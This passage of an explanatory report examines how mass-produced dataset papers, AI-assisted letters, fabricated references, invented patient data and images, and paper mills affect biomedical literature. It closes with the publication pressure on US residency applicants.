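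Maupin and colleagues also tested whether AI could turn an existing paper into one that passes as new. Journals use plagiarism software that compares a manuscript's wording with published text, so it has trouble catching a paper that repeats the same content in different words. The researchers had LLMs rewrite published NHANES papers into three test manuscripts, and none would have triggered the usual warnings. The test was small, with only three manuscripts and one plagiarism program, and a person still had to correct errors in the LLMs' output. But it shows that a clean plagiarism report is very weak evidence that a paper's findings are new.

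### From NHANES to other datasets

The template doesn't depend on NHANES, so Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, looked at 36 health and biomedical datasets. For each, they counted papers from 2014 to 2022 and forecast the numbers for 2023 to 2025 using ARIMA, a standard method that projects a series from its own past. They excluded four datasets because they had too few papers and one because researchers had only recently gained access to it. Of the remaining 31, nine had more papers in 2025 than the top of the forecast's 95% range.

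Spick and colleagues report when six of the nine left their earlier trend:

| Dataset | What it contains | Year of the break | Papers in 2025 compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES | Health survey of the US population | 2023 | 2.4 times |
| FinnGen | Genetic and health data from Finland | 2023 | 5.5 times |
| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death by country | 2023 | 3.2 times |
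| FAERS | Reports of suspected drug side effects sent to the US drug regulator | 2024 | 5.6 times |
| TriNetX | Patient records from a network of hospitals | 2025 | 8.0 times |
| CDC WONDER | US death records and other public health statistics | 2025 | 17.4 times |

The other three are UK Biobank, a Chinese survey of older people called CHARLS, and MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records. The number of papers using them grew between 2.3 and 2.9 times. The number mentioning genomics, a more mature field that Spick and colleagues used for comparison, grew 1.4 times.

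The nine datasets were used in 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than the old trends predicted. Spick and colleagues did not read the individual papers, so the excess is not a count of bad ones. UK Biobank, for example, has released new kinds of data over the years, which would also attract more good research. But the titles also became more alike. The share of titles on CDC WONDER data that contained the word "trends" rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Most of these studies used the same trend-fitting program and the same sequence of steps.

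China contributed the most to the growth in seven of the nine datasets. Pakistan contributed the most to the growth in CDC WONDER papers, with its authors publishing 1 in 2022 and 553 in 2025. The growth in TriNetX papers came mainly from the United States, where medical schools sent many of them to conferences, so demand for quick papers exists in rich countries too. *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies* warns that serious researchers in China may be the biggest victims of paper mills, because readers may dismiss their work along with the mills' papers.

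Mendelian randomization, the subject of that article, is a second template, used in many of the papers on genetic datasets such as FinnGen. People inherit gene variants more or less at random. If a variant raises cholesterol, and people who carry it also have more heart attacks, this suggests that cholesterol causes heart attacks, provided the variant doesn't affect the heart in some other way. In the two-sample version, the author takes the link between variant and cholesterol from one published study and the link between variant and heart attacks from another. Both come as free summary tables, and an online platform automates much of the calculation. According to the same article, this software has opened the method to researchers in poorer institutions and has probably reduced simple errors. It also makes it easy to test hundreds of pairs of risk factors and diseases without checking whether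 the variants affect the disease in some other way.

Global Burden of Disease papers often require no regression, because the project has already estimated the numbers for each disease and country. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* questions how far an extract from those published estimates counts as original work.

### Letters to the editor

In summer 2025 Carlos Chaccour, a physician-scientist at the University of Navarra, learned that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had received a letter criticising his new malaria paper. The letter was well written, but it cited Chaccour's own earlier work for claims that don't appear in it. Its last author, a physician in Qatar, published no letters in 2024 and more than 80 in 2025, in journals covering 58 subjects.

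Letters are among the easiest papers to write with a chatbot. They usually skip peer review but still count as publications on a CV. The author only has to give the chatbot a recent article and ask for objections to it. Seth Leopold, who edits *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, told Science that these letters often point out limitations already listed in the paper they criticise (*Letters to scientific journals surge as 'prolific debutante' authors likely use AI*, 2025). His journal received 43 letters in the first half of 2025, more than in any earlier full year, and a detector flagged 21 of them as AI-written.

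In *Robot pen pals*, Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues then examined all the letters in PubMed from 2005 to September 2025, more than 730,000. The annual number rose in three steps. They attributed the first, in 2013, to a change in how MEDLINE indexed letters. The second coincided with the pandemic in 2020, and the third with the spread of chatbots in 2023. They also identified nearly 8,000 authors whose output went from the bottom 5% in 2005–2022 to the top 5% in 2023–2025. These people made up 3% of active letter writers but published 22% of the letters in the later period, nearly 23,000.

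The 22% figure includes many people who are nothing like the physician in Qatar. The group's 8,000 authors published nearly 23,000 letters in almost three years, which is about three each, or somewhat more if members signed letters together. Chaccour and colleagues also selected the group for having risen, so its share was bound to rise too. Two other results don't have this weakness. Standard economic measures of concentration, applied to letters instead of money, show inequality rising sharply from 2023. And the number of newcomers who published ten or more letters in the first year they published any rose by 376% after chatbots came into general use, according to *The crisis of manufactured scholarship*. McGill University describes one author who went from no letters in 2023 to 234 in 2024.

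The direct evidence of AI use comes from one person's letters. Chaccour and colleagues ran 81 letters by the physician in Qatar through Pangram, the commercial detector that She used on journal articles. The letters scored 80 on average on a 100-point scale of likely AI use, and the physician had declared AI use in 13 of them. As a control, they tested 74 letters that another prolific author had published in the late 2000s, which scored zero on average. Running the whole collection through a detector was too difficult, so nobody knows what share of the 23,000 letters an LLM wrote.

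Some AI-written criticism is harder to answer than these letters. In *Letter Mills*, Maier (2026) describes critics who find a detail that a paper leaves open, fill it with their own assumption, and have an AI work out the consequences in elaborate mathematics. The equations may be correct even when the assumption is wrong, and the paper's authors have to find the mistake.

Opinion pieces in general seem more likely to contain AI text than reports of data. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) ran a detector on 7,251 medical articles published since January 2022 and flagged 6.7% of invited commentaries, compared with 2.2% of original investigations and 1.4% of research letters, which are short reports of new data. Editors ask for invited commentaries, so the people who write them are unlikely to be mass-producing papers.

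### Reviews and meta-analyses

A meta-analysis is the part of a systematic review that pools the results of earlier studies into one estimate. Like a dataset paper, a systematic review needs no new data and always follows the same steps. *The role of reviewers in the era of systematic reviews and meta-analysis* reports that paper mills produce these reviews on demand by recycling existing material. An author can produce a new review by changing the drug, the disease or the outcome, or by repeating an old review with a few recent trials added.

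AI can do more and more of this work. Chen, She and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking bias in the evidence ecosystem*, built an AI agent to screen literature, extract data and judge the quality of studies, and assembled a collection of 311,751 meta-analyses. They were looking for bias in the published evidence, but a paper mill could use such an agent for the same steps.

Systematic reviews lack a count like the ones for NHANES papers and letters. Kumbasar and Durukan (2026), in *Insights into systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, describe exponential growth and much redundancy, and see AI as a further threat. But *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* dates the exponential growth to the past two decades, most of which came before ChatGPT. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* searched for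 health-related reviews that reported using AI tools and found only 111, the earliest from 2013 and 38 from the first nine months of 2025. That is a tiny fraction of the reviews published, but because few authors declare AI use, it is weak evidence of how many used it.

The best comparison between reviews and other papers comes from outside medicine. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) examined computer-science papers on arXiv from 2023 to 2025. It estimated LLM-generated content at 21% for reviews and 14% for other papers. The detector Pangram produced similar estimates of 20% and 11%. Medical reviews may well show the same pattern, since a review is mostly prose about other people's work. But more AI text in reviews would not mean that AI had increased the number of reviews.

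### Is AI the cause?

The numbers of papers using three of the datasets departed from their earlier trends in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, and letters jumped in the same year, which is consistent with LLM use. But Suchak, Maupin, Spick and their colleagues did not measure LLM use in the dataset papers. They counted papers and compared titles. The plagiarism test showed what an LLM can do, but not how many authors had used one.

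Some of the growth also started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Fewer than 4 single-factor NHANES papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2020, but the figures from Suchak and colleagues imply 11 in 2021, and there were 33 in 2022. Journals take months to review a manuscript, so nearly all the 2022 papers must have been finished before ChatGPT existed. Two-sample Mendelian randomization was already spreading in 2016.

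Easier software is one rival explanation. At least one of the R packages for NHANES data was last updated in 2019, and the Mendelian randomization platform also predates chatbots. But free data and convenient tools can't explain all of the growth. The Cancer Genome Atlas offers automated access to its data, yet papers on it fell by about a fifth between 2022 and 2025. Papers on CHARLS and MIMIC grew strongly, even though researchers must apply or obtain credentials before using the data.

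Paper mills are another possible explanation. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected mill papers over the past 20 years, so the trade was large well before chatbots. A mill with a working template for one dataset can adapt it to the next. That would explain why papers using different datasets took off in different years better than LLMs would, since LLMs became available to everyone at once. Spick and colleagues suggest that people discovered the datasets at different times, and they saw no sign that anyone was abandoning the older ones. They also say that outsiders can't easily tell a mill from many individuals who each use an LLM.

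These explanations are compatible. Before 2023, someone with a template still had to know some programming and write acceptable English, or pay someone who could. LLMs remove most of that need. The most likely explanation for the dataset figures is that software and paper mills started the growth and LLMs sped it up, though no study has measured how much each contributed.

The evidence that AI is the cause is stronger for letters than for dataset papers. A letter needs no dataset or statistical package, so easier-to-use software can't explain why a physician would go from no letters to more than 80 in a year. The pressure to publish existed long before 2023, and mills could have sold letters then too, but no chatbot could yet read an article on any subject and write a plausible objection to it within minutes.

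## How much of the new literature is fabricated?

Most of the formulaic papers and mass-produced letters discuss real data or real articles, but an author can also fabricate a reference, a group of patients, an image or a whole study. References are the easiest to check, because anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists without asking a hospital for its records. Researchers have checked tens of millions of them. There are no similar counts for data and images, and the evidence comes mainly from experiments that compare fakes with the real thing or ask experts to spot them.

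### The *Lancet* audit of references

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published the best-known count of fabricated citations in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describes their method. They took 2,471,758 papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection, dated from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026. These papers contained 125.6 million references, and 97.1 million of those had a PubMed identifier, a number that leads to one record in the database.

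The team looked for references with a plausible title but an identifier that leads to an unrelated paper. Software picked out these mismatches and, partly with an LLM, set aside those caused only by formatting, such as an abbreviated title. It then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other large catalogues, Crossref and OpenAlex. The team counted a reference as fabricated if the cited work appeared in none of the four, and otherwise as an error, meaning a real paper with the wrong identifier. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

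The team reported both the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference and the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. These rates are easy to mix up.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

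One in 277 is about 36 papers in 10,000. Those papers contain the 56.9 references, an average of about 1.6 each. The "12-fold" increase in many news reports refers to the number of references, while the share of affected papers rose about tenfold.

The team found only one or two fabricated references in 91% of the affected papers, and three or more in the other 246. At the extreme, 18 of the 30 references they checked in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery did not exist. Topaz described another suspicious case to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026). Two names kept recurring in the author lists of 11 papers that appeared in one journal within a year. The papers covered unrelated fields and contained 15 fabricated references in total.

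### What the audit could miss

Human reviewers checked a sample of the flagged references and found that 91% were fabricated, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms. The team did not measure what share of all fabricated references the system caught.

The audit probably missed a large share of fabricated references. It didn't check the 28.5 million references without an identifier, and a fabricated reference seems more likely than a real one to be among them. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed record, so a reference to it has an identifier only if a person or software attached a wrong one. The audit also covered only open-access papers.

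Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, complained that the short *Lancet* letter gave too few details of the method. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes her and other critics.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched by title rather than by identifier for 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, including a 10% sample of recent PubMed Central papers. Some real references have no match because the title was misread or the source is obscure, for example, and this share held roughly steady until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated it as a baseline and attributed any increase above it to LLMs. By August 2025 the increase in PubMed Central was 0.27% of references, or about 8,140 in that month alone, twice as many as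 Topaz's team found in three years.

The papers in the *Lancet* audit cite about 51 works each, so 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers is roughly 0.01% of all references. Zhao's rate is more than 20 times higher, but still only about one reference in 370. Much of the gap probably comes from references that Topaz's team could not check. Some may come from Zhao's assumption that only LLMs made references harder to match after 2022. If databases list recent publications slowly, for example, a few real papers would count as fakes. So the *Lancet* figure is close to a minimum, and Zhao's is a rougher estimate of the total.

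Both groups found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors began leaving citations to AI in large numbers only once chatbots could search and assemble literature. This fits the dates better than Topaz's explanation, publication delays, because a biomedical paper typically takes only 100 to 200 days from submission to publication.

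Neither audit can prove the cause. The *Lancet* team lists paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possibilities. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in arXiv papers whose wording suggested heavier LLM use. In PubMed Central, papers with unmatched references had senior authors who had published 27% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors. Small teams also had higher rates of unmatched references than large ones.

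### Few corrections

When Topaz's team checked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. That leaves about 45 with a correction, retraction or other notice. Some of the affected papers were only weeks old, and in most cases probably nobody had told the journal.

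Journals don't always act quickly on complaints, though. In November 2025 the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published an article that criticised PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. PubPeer users soon listed five of the article's references that do not appear to exist. One credited Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, with a *Nature* article he never wrote. A year later the journal had not updated the article, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

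Reviewers and editors also catch few false references before publication. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the false references were still there.

### How an honest author ends up with a false reference

Topaz began the audit after nearly publishing a false reference himself. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked every citation because he knew that chatbots invent references. He still missed one that the chatbot had made up, and the journal's editor noticed it. He thinks many of the papers with one or two fabricated references come from authors who made the same mistake.

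A chatbot that does not search a database writes a reference the same way it writes any other sentence. The result has the right format, a plausible title and often the names of real specialists. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published papers and asked the models, which had no web search, to supply it. Of 24,518 answers, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find anywhere.

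The rate varied widely between models. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated 98.4% of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the answers it did give were fabricated. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% on average.

When a model did name a real paper, it got the full author list right only 51.7% of the time. In the incorrect lists, it usually gave the correct first author and made up the others. An author who checks only that the title exists would miss these errors. Fifty of the 69 passages contained a fabricated reference when published, but the models almost never reproduced it. They invented a different one instead, which makes a blacklist of known fakes much less useful.

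These rates do not describe what authors get today, because the newest model tested dates from May 2026 and many authors now use tools that search the web. Searching helps a great deal. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared chatbots' answers about a childhood operation. The medical search tool OpenEvidence gave 47 references, and reviewers could verify all of them. DeepSeek, a general chatbot, invented 13 of its 39.

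False references also spread without AI. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work when other papers cite it, even if it has no record of the work, so an author who looks up a false reference there can find an entry that seems to confirm it. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced a nonexistent work that was cited in papers dated 2019 and 2021, before any chatbot was in wide use. Careless copying makes the problem worse. In a later article, Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% pasted ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them.

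Whether a false reference is fraud depends partly on what it is used for. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Hosseini and Resnik (2026) argue that it can be misconduct when the citations serve as the paper's data. In a systematic review, the cited studies are the evidence, so inventing one is much like inventing a patient. A false reference in the introduction to a sound clinical trial does not change the trial's results. This is a reason not to read "1 in 277" as the share of fake papers.

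### Invented patients

Nobody has counted papers with AI-made patient data, because journals seldom see the data. The closest thing to an audit predates ChatGPT. Editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined the individual patient records behind 153 clinical trials submitted between 2017 and 2020. They judged that 44% contained false data and 26% fabricated data, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. These were submissions to one journal, so the figures are weak evidence about published trials in general, but they show how much editors can find when they have the records.

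Without the underlying patient data, a sceptical reader can only test the published summary. One test, called GRIM, checks whether an average is arithmetically possible. If 20 patients each give a whole-number pain score, the total must be a whole number, so the average can be 3.45 or 3.50 but not 3.47. Such tests catch careless fabrication but are much less useful when the data are internally consistent. According to the same article, fabricated patient data can be plausible enough that automated checks don't flag them.

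LLMs can produce records of that sort, and researchers have good reasons to want them. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) compared data from GPT-4o with a real database of surgical patients, hoping that artificial records could replace real ones where privacy rules restrict access. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs each produce records for 1,000 imaginary hip-fracture patients and compared them with real hospital records. In two of these datasets, the averages differed from the real ones by 0.027 and 0.164 standard deviations. This was an easy test because the LLMs had been given the real averages. Momosaki and colleagues stress that a statistical match does not make the records clinically valid.

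Both groups compared artificial numbers with real ones. A better test for journals would be to give experienced statisticians a mixture of real and invented trials and ask them which are invented.

### Scans and laboratory images

Researchers have run blind tests with medical images, but such tests are missing for data. In a study published in *Radiology* in March 2026, Mickael Tordjman of Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and colleagues showed X-rays to 17 radiologists from six countries, some still in training and others with up to 40 years of experience. In the first round, 77 of the 154 images were real and ChatGPT had made the other 77, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (2026). The radiologists did not know at first that any were artificial, and only 41% of them suspected it. Once they knew, they classified about 75% of the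 images correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%, according to Particle.news' *Deepfake X-Rays Can Fool Radiologists and AI, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

The first result matters more for journals, since a reviewer who receives a case report has no particular reason to suspect the X-ray.

Images from newer generators are harder to detect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, mixed 320 real chest X-rays with 1,280 artificial ones. Four radiologists judged each image separately and recognised 45.0% of the artificial ones. The rate ranged from 30% to 64%, depending on the generator and how the researchers used it. The radiologists accepted 92.4% of the real X-rays as real, so they weren't simply guessing. They tended to accept images as real,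 calling 38% of them artificial when the true share was 80%. They did better when they saw a fake they had missed next to a real X-ray of the same disease, but reviewers don't normally have a real one for comparison.

The most common standard image in laboratory research is probably the western blot, a row of dark bands whose strength shows how much of a protein a sample contains. The bands are simple shapes, and a small change to one can reverse a study's conclusion. *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* describes a test on 104 blots and photographs of tumours, some of them altered with AI. Twenty-four reviewers with PhDs judged whether images were altered with 50.5% accuracy, no better than chance. Given one altered and one genuine image, the best commercial detector would rate the altered one as more suspicious 79% of the time, compared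 with 50% by chance.

Free detectors did worse in an earlier test. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, ran three of them on 48 AI-made blots and 48 real ones from before the AI era. One caught 46 of the fakes but flagged 22 real blots. Another flagged 6 real blots but caught only 9 fakes.

These experiments show that fake images can get through, but they don't measure how many have. No one has counted fake images the way Topaz's team counted fake references, and doing so would be much harder because there is no catalogue of real X-rays to search. The researchers also tested images alone, whereas a reviewer has the rest of the paper and can ask for the original files, which are harder to fake convincingly than a single picture.

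### Papers that resemble paper-mill products

To estimate how many papers are entirely fabricated, researchers need a sign of fabrication that is visible in the paper itself. Scancar and colleagues used the wording of titles and abstracts, since many paper mills seem to work from templates. They screened the cancer literature and published the results in the *BMJ* in January 2026.

They started with 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted and that Retraction Watch's database lists as paper-mill products. They added an equal number of presumably genuine papers and used the combined set to train BERT, a language model that sorts text instead of writing it. BERT learned to score single sentences, and the average over the title and abstract decided whether to flag a paper. They then tested it on papers it had not seen:

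| Test set | Mill papers caught | Genuine papers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from the same source | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) |
| Separate list from volunteer fraud hunters | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) |

The model also flagged 72% of 873 cancer papers that earlier researchers had found suspicious because of wrong cell lines or gene sequences. It had no access to that information, so this is good evidence that it picks up more than the quirks of one list.

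Scancar and colleagues then ran it on 2,647,471 original cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 (9.87%). The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. Even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the share passed 10% in 2022.

A flagged paper may be genuine. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 cancer papers come from mills. The model catches 87 of them and, at the higher error rate, also flags about 39 of the 900 genuine ones. About 31% of its flags are then wrong, close to the 30% that Scancar and colleagues give. A flagged share of 9.87% implies that about 7% of cancer papers come from mills if the error rate is 4.4%, or about 10% if it is 0.9%.

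Both error rates may be higher for ordinary papers. The genuine papers came largely from four elite journals and from Sweden, Finland, Norway and Taiwan. Only 5% of the genuine papers in the training set had authors at Chinese institutions, and all of those papers were in the elite journals. The model flagged 36% of all Chinese cancer papers, against 2% of American ones. It may partly have learned to recognize how doctors at ordinary Chinese hospitals write.

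Scancar and colleagues answer that Chinese papers made up 90% of the mill papers the model missed, so it does not seem to over-flag Chinese work. This is a weak defence because most known mill papers are Chinese, so most of the missed ones would be too, whether or not the model over-flags genuine Chinese papers. Checking a random sample of Chinese papers by hand would settle the question.

The model is least informative about the years since ChatGPT's release. The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may be stopping more fakes, that PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers, or that mills may have replaced their old templates with AI. In the last case, a model trained mostly on older fakes would flag fewer papers while the real number of fakes kept rising.

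### Why the estimates differ

Scancar and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 3% of papers in biology and medicine come from paper mills. In an interview with IAI, John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor of medicine known for arguing that most published research findings are false, cites a study that put the share of entirely fake biomedical papers at 5.8% for 2023. At his figure of about three million biomedical papers a year, that would be around 174,000 fakes. Among manuscripts submitted to journals, the reported share from mills ranges from 2% to 46%.

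These numbers measure different things:

| Estimate | What it counts | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | Open-access papers in early 2026 with a fabricated reference | Misses many fakes, and most of these papers may be otherwise genuine |
| 3% | Mill papers in biology and medicine | Earlier data and different criteria |
| 5.8% | Entirely fake biomedical papers in 2023 | Nobody can confirm most suspected fakes |
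| 9.87% | Cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 that resemble mill products | Perhaps a third are false alarms |
| 26% | Trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* with fabricated data | One journal, and before peer review |
| 2% to 46% | Mill manuscripts among submissions | Varies by journal, and editors reject many |

Cancer research probably has more fakes than medicine as a whole, because the pressure to publish is high and some of its laboratory results are easy to invent. Submissions should also contain more fakes than published papers, since editors stop some of them. The remaining differences between the estimates come mostly from which warning sign the researchers chose and how much evidence they required. Most of the estimates are consistent with paper mills producing between 3% and 10% of biomedical papers, a wide range, but none of them measures the share that AI produced.

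### Hindawi, before the chatbots

The largest known clean-up mostly concerned papers from before the chatbot era. After buying the open-access publisher Hindawi, the American publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill papers and closed 19 journals within two years. More of the retracted mill papers in Scancar's training data came from Hindawi than from any other publisher. The publication dates in that set cluster around 2022, so journals must have received most of the papers before ChatGPT came out.

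Even a clean-up on that scale removes far fewer papers than are estimated to be fabricated. Scancar's model flagged 26,457 cancer papers from one year in the early 2020s. If a third of those were false alarms, more than 17,000 would remain, well above Hindawi's total for all subjects.

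## Why do medical applicants and doctors need so many publications?

Wiley retracted thousands of papers, but the people who wanted those papers still need publications to win training places and promotions. The best figures come from the United States, where new doctors list their research on a standard form when they compete for specialist training.

### How US doctors get a training place

After medical school, a US doctor spends three to seven years in residency, which is paid specialist training in a hospital. Most applicants use the Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS), run by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). Programmes interview some applicants and rank them, applicants rank the programmes, and a national computer system called the Match pairs them. In 2026, 48,050 applicants submitted a ranking and programmes offered 44,344 places, according to Fierce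 Healthcare's *Match Day 2026* (2026). There were nearly enough places for everyone, but many applicants want the same few specialties and hospitals.

Many programmes receive more than 100 applications for each place, according to The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Research Arms Race in Residency Selection*, a post on a physician's blog about medical training. A programme director can see at a glance who has the longer list of publications, but has to read the work to find out whether it is any good.

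Until 2022, directors could also compare scores on Step 1, the first part of the US medical licensing exam. Step 1 then became pass/fail. *Defusing the Neurosurgery Arms Race* (Hilvert, Sundrani and colleagues, 2026) notes that many medical schools had already dropped grades, class ranks and honours. The next part of the exam, Step 2 CK, still has a score, which matters a great deal. But *Charting Outcomes in the Match* (The Sheriff of Sodium, 2026) reports that Step 2 CK scores have risen and bunched together, so they separate applicants less well than before.

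Many residency directors and students expected research to matter more after the change to Step 1. *Medical student research productivity and scholarly impact* (Hausner, Yi et al., 2026) cites a 2021 survey in which 41% of residency directors said meaningful research would become more important for interview offers. In another survey, 60% of students planned to spend time on research that they would otherwise have spent preparing for Step 1.

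Directors differ in how they use an applicant's publication list. Dyess, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosurgery Program Directors’ Perspectives on the Role of Research in Residency Matching*, interviewed only 31 of the 118 US neurosurgery directors in early 2024. Most said they valued quality over quantity, and one complained about applicants with 50 publications and no impact. Others took a long list as a sign of dedication and work ethic. Research was a small factor at some programmes, while others would not interview anyone without a substantial research record. A director who prefers quality in principle may still rely on the count when hundreds of applications arrive.

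Neurosurgery is an extreme case. Most of the roughly 14,000 residency programmes in the United States are not centred on research, according to Douglas McGee, a former emergency medicine programme director, in *Does medical student research outweigh other experiences in the Match?* (Murphy, 2025), an American Medical Association (AMA) article.

### What an average of ten items means

The abstracts, presentations and publications that an applicant reports are counted together as research items. Seniors at US medical schools granting the MD degree who matched in their preferred specialty averaged 4.2 items in 2014 and 10.0 in 2024. Applicants with the DO degree, the other US qualification for physicians, averaged 4.3 in 2024, according to Murphy (2026), in *What ERAS application changes could mean for future Match cycles*. Matched applicants in competitive specialties averaged far more, with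 23.8 items in orthopaedic surgery, 27.7 in dermatology, 34.7 in plastic surgery and 37.4 in neurosurgery.

Most of the 37.4 items are probably not papers, because one study can produce several items. Suppose a student reviews the records of 60 surgical patients. She shows a poster at her school's research day and another at a national conference, the conference's journal prints her abstract, and the full paper comes out a year later. She can list four items. If four other students worked on the project, each of them can list the same four, and the study adds 20 items to the national total. Hilvert and colleagues cite an analysis of people who started neurosurgery training between 2017 and 2021, a different period from the one the 37.4 figure covers. These trainees had an average of about 5.6 peer-reviewed papers, and half had three or fewer.

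A few very long lists also pull the average up. If nine applicants have 6 items each and a tenth has 100, the average is 15.4. The Sheriff of Sodium shows AAMC figures in which the top tenth of applicants listed around 100 items or more, even in less competitive specialties. A typical applicant who compares herself with the published average will think she is behind.

In most specialties, the average applicant who failed to match in 2024 had more research items than the average successful applicant in 2014. Matched applicants still tend to have more items than unmatched ones. In neurosurgery in 2024, matched applicants averaged 37 items and unmatched ones 31, according to Doximity's *The Quiet Corruption of Medical Research*, an essay by a lung specialist. In dermatology the averages were 27.7 and 19.0, according to the admissions consultancy MedEdits' *Dermatology Residency Match*. However,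 applicants with many items may also have higher exam scores or come from better-connected schools.

### Before and after 2022

The average number of items per applicant was rising long before Step 1 became pass/fail. In an analysis published in April 2026, researchers tested whether the rise had sped up, using the records of 91,992 MD seniors in 22 specialties. They projected the 2016 to 2022 trend forward to 2024 and got 9.21 items per applicant, while applicants actually reported an average of 10.30. The difference of about 1.1 items is small compared with the rise from 4.2 to 10.0 over the decade, so the earlier trend accounts for most of that rise.

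Research also made up 36% of the activities applicants listed, compared with a projected 25%. Work made up 45% rather than the projected 51%, and volunteering 19% rather than 22%. But ERAS had begun to limit each applicant to ten experiences. Applicants will keep the ones they think directors care about, so some of the shift may be in what they reported rather than what they did.

A research experience is an activity, such as a summer in a laboratory, and research items are what came out of it. *Changes in Research Productivity Metrics Among Residency Applicants* (Chundi and Chinmay, 2026) found that applicants across 23 specialties listed 1.69 fewer research experiences and 4.41 more research items in 2025 than the average for 2020 to 2022. The limit of ten experiences probably explains part of the first change, because applicants had to cut research entries along with others. It can't explain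 the rise in items, which have no limit. Students may be getting more papers out of each project, splitting one project into several papers, or writing faster with software, but these totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

The 2025 AMA article reports the sharpest change. Aaron Kiel, a medical student, found that research items among first-year residents rose by an average of 18.4% between the 2022–23 and 2023–24 application cycles, with increases in 22 of 24 specialties. By his reckoning, 2023–24 was the first cycle after the Step 1 change, but its applicants were also the first to have had ChatGPT for most of a year before applying, so the timing is consistent with either explanation.

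### Why applicants can't stop

The number of places is fixed, so an applicant who moves up in the ranking pushes someone else down. Hilvert and colleagues call this a positional arms race, in which a publication list helps only if it is longer than other people's.

A small model shows the mechanism. Two applicants with equal records compete for one place, which each of them values at 100 points. The programme takes whoever has more publications and tosses a coin if they are level, so a tie is worth 50 points to each. One more paper costs an applicant some amount of time or money. The table shows what the first applicant can expect:

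| | Rival adds nothing | Rival adds a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant adds nothing | 50 | 0 |
| Applicant adds a paper | 100 − cost | 50 − cost |

Suppose two equally qualified applicants compete for one training place, worth 100 points to each, and the one with more papers gets it. Whatever the rival does, adding a paper leaves an applicant better off by an average of 50 points, minus the effort of producing it. If that effort is worth 30 points, both add a paper, their chances are equal again, and each ends up with an average of 20 points instead of 50. An applicant who stops alone gets nothing. If the effort is worth 60 points, neither adds a paper. When an LLM cuts the effort from 60 points to 5, both add one, and journals receive two more papers while the number of training places stays the same.

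Program directors look at more than the number of publications, so one more helps an applicant less than it would if only the count mattered. Suppose it raises the applicant's chances by 3 percentage points. Few applicants would spend months on a paper for that gain, but some might spend an evening. Faster writing should therefore increase the number of minor papers most.

Papers that are quick to write also make an applicant's publication list less informative. When a paper took months, finishing several was some evidence of a student's persistence. If a student can produce one in an evening, a program director learns much less from the number of papers.

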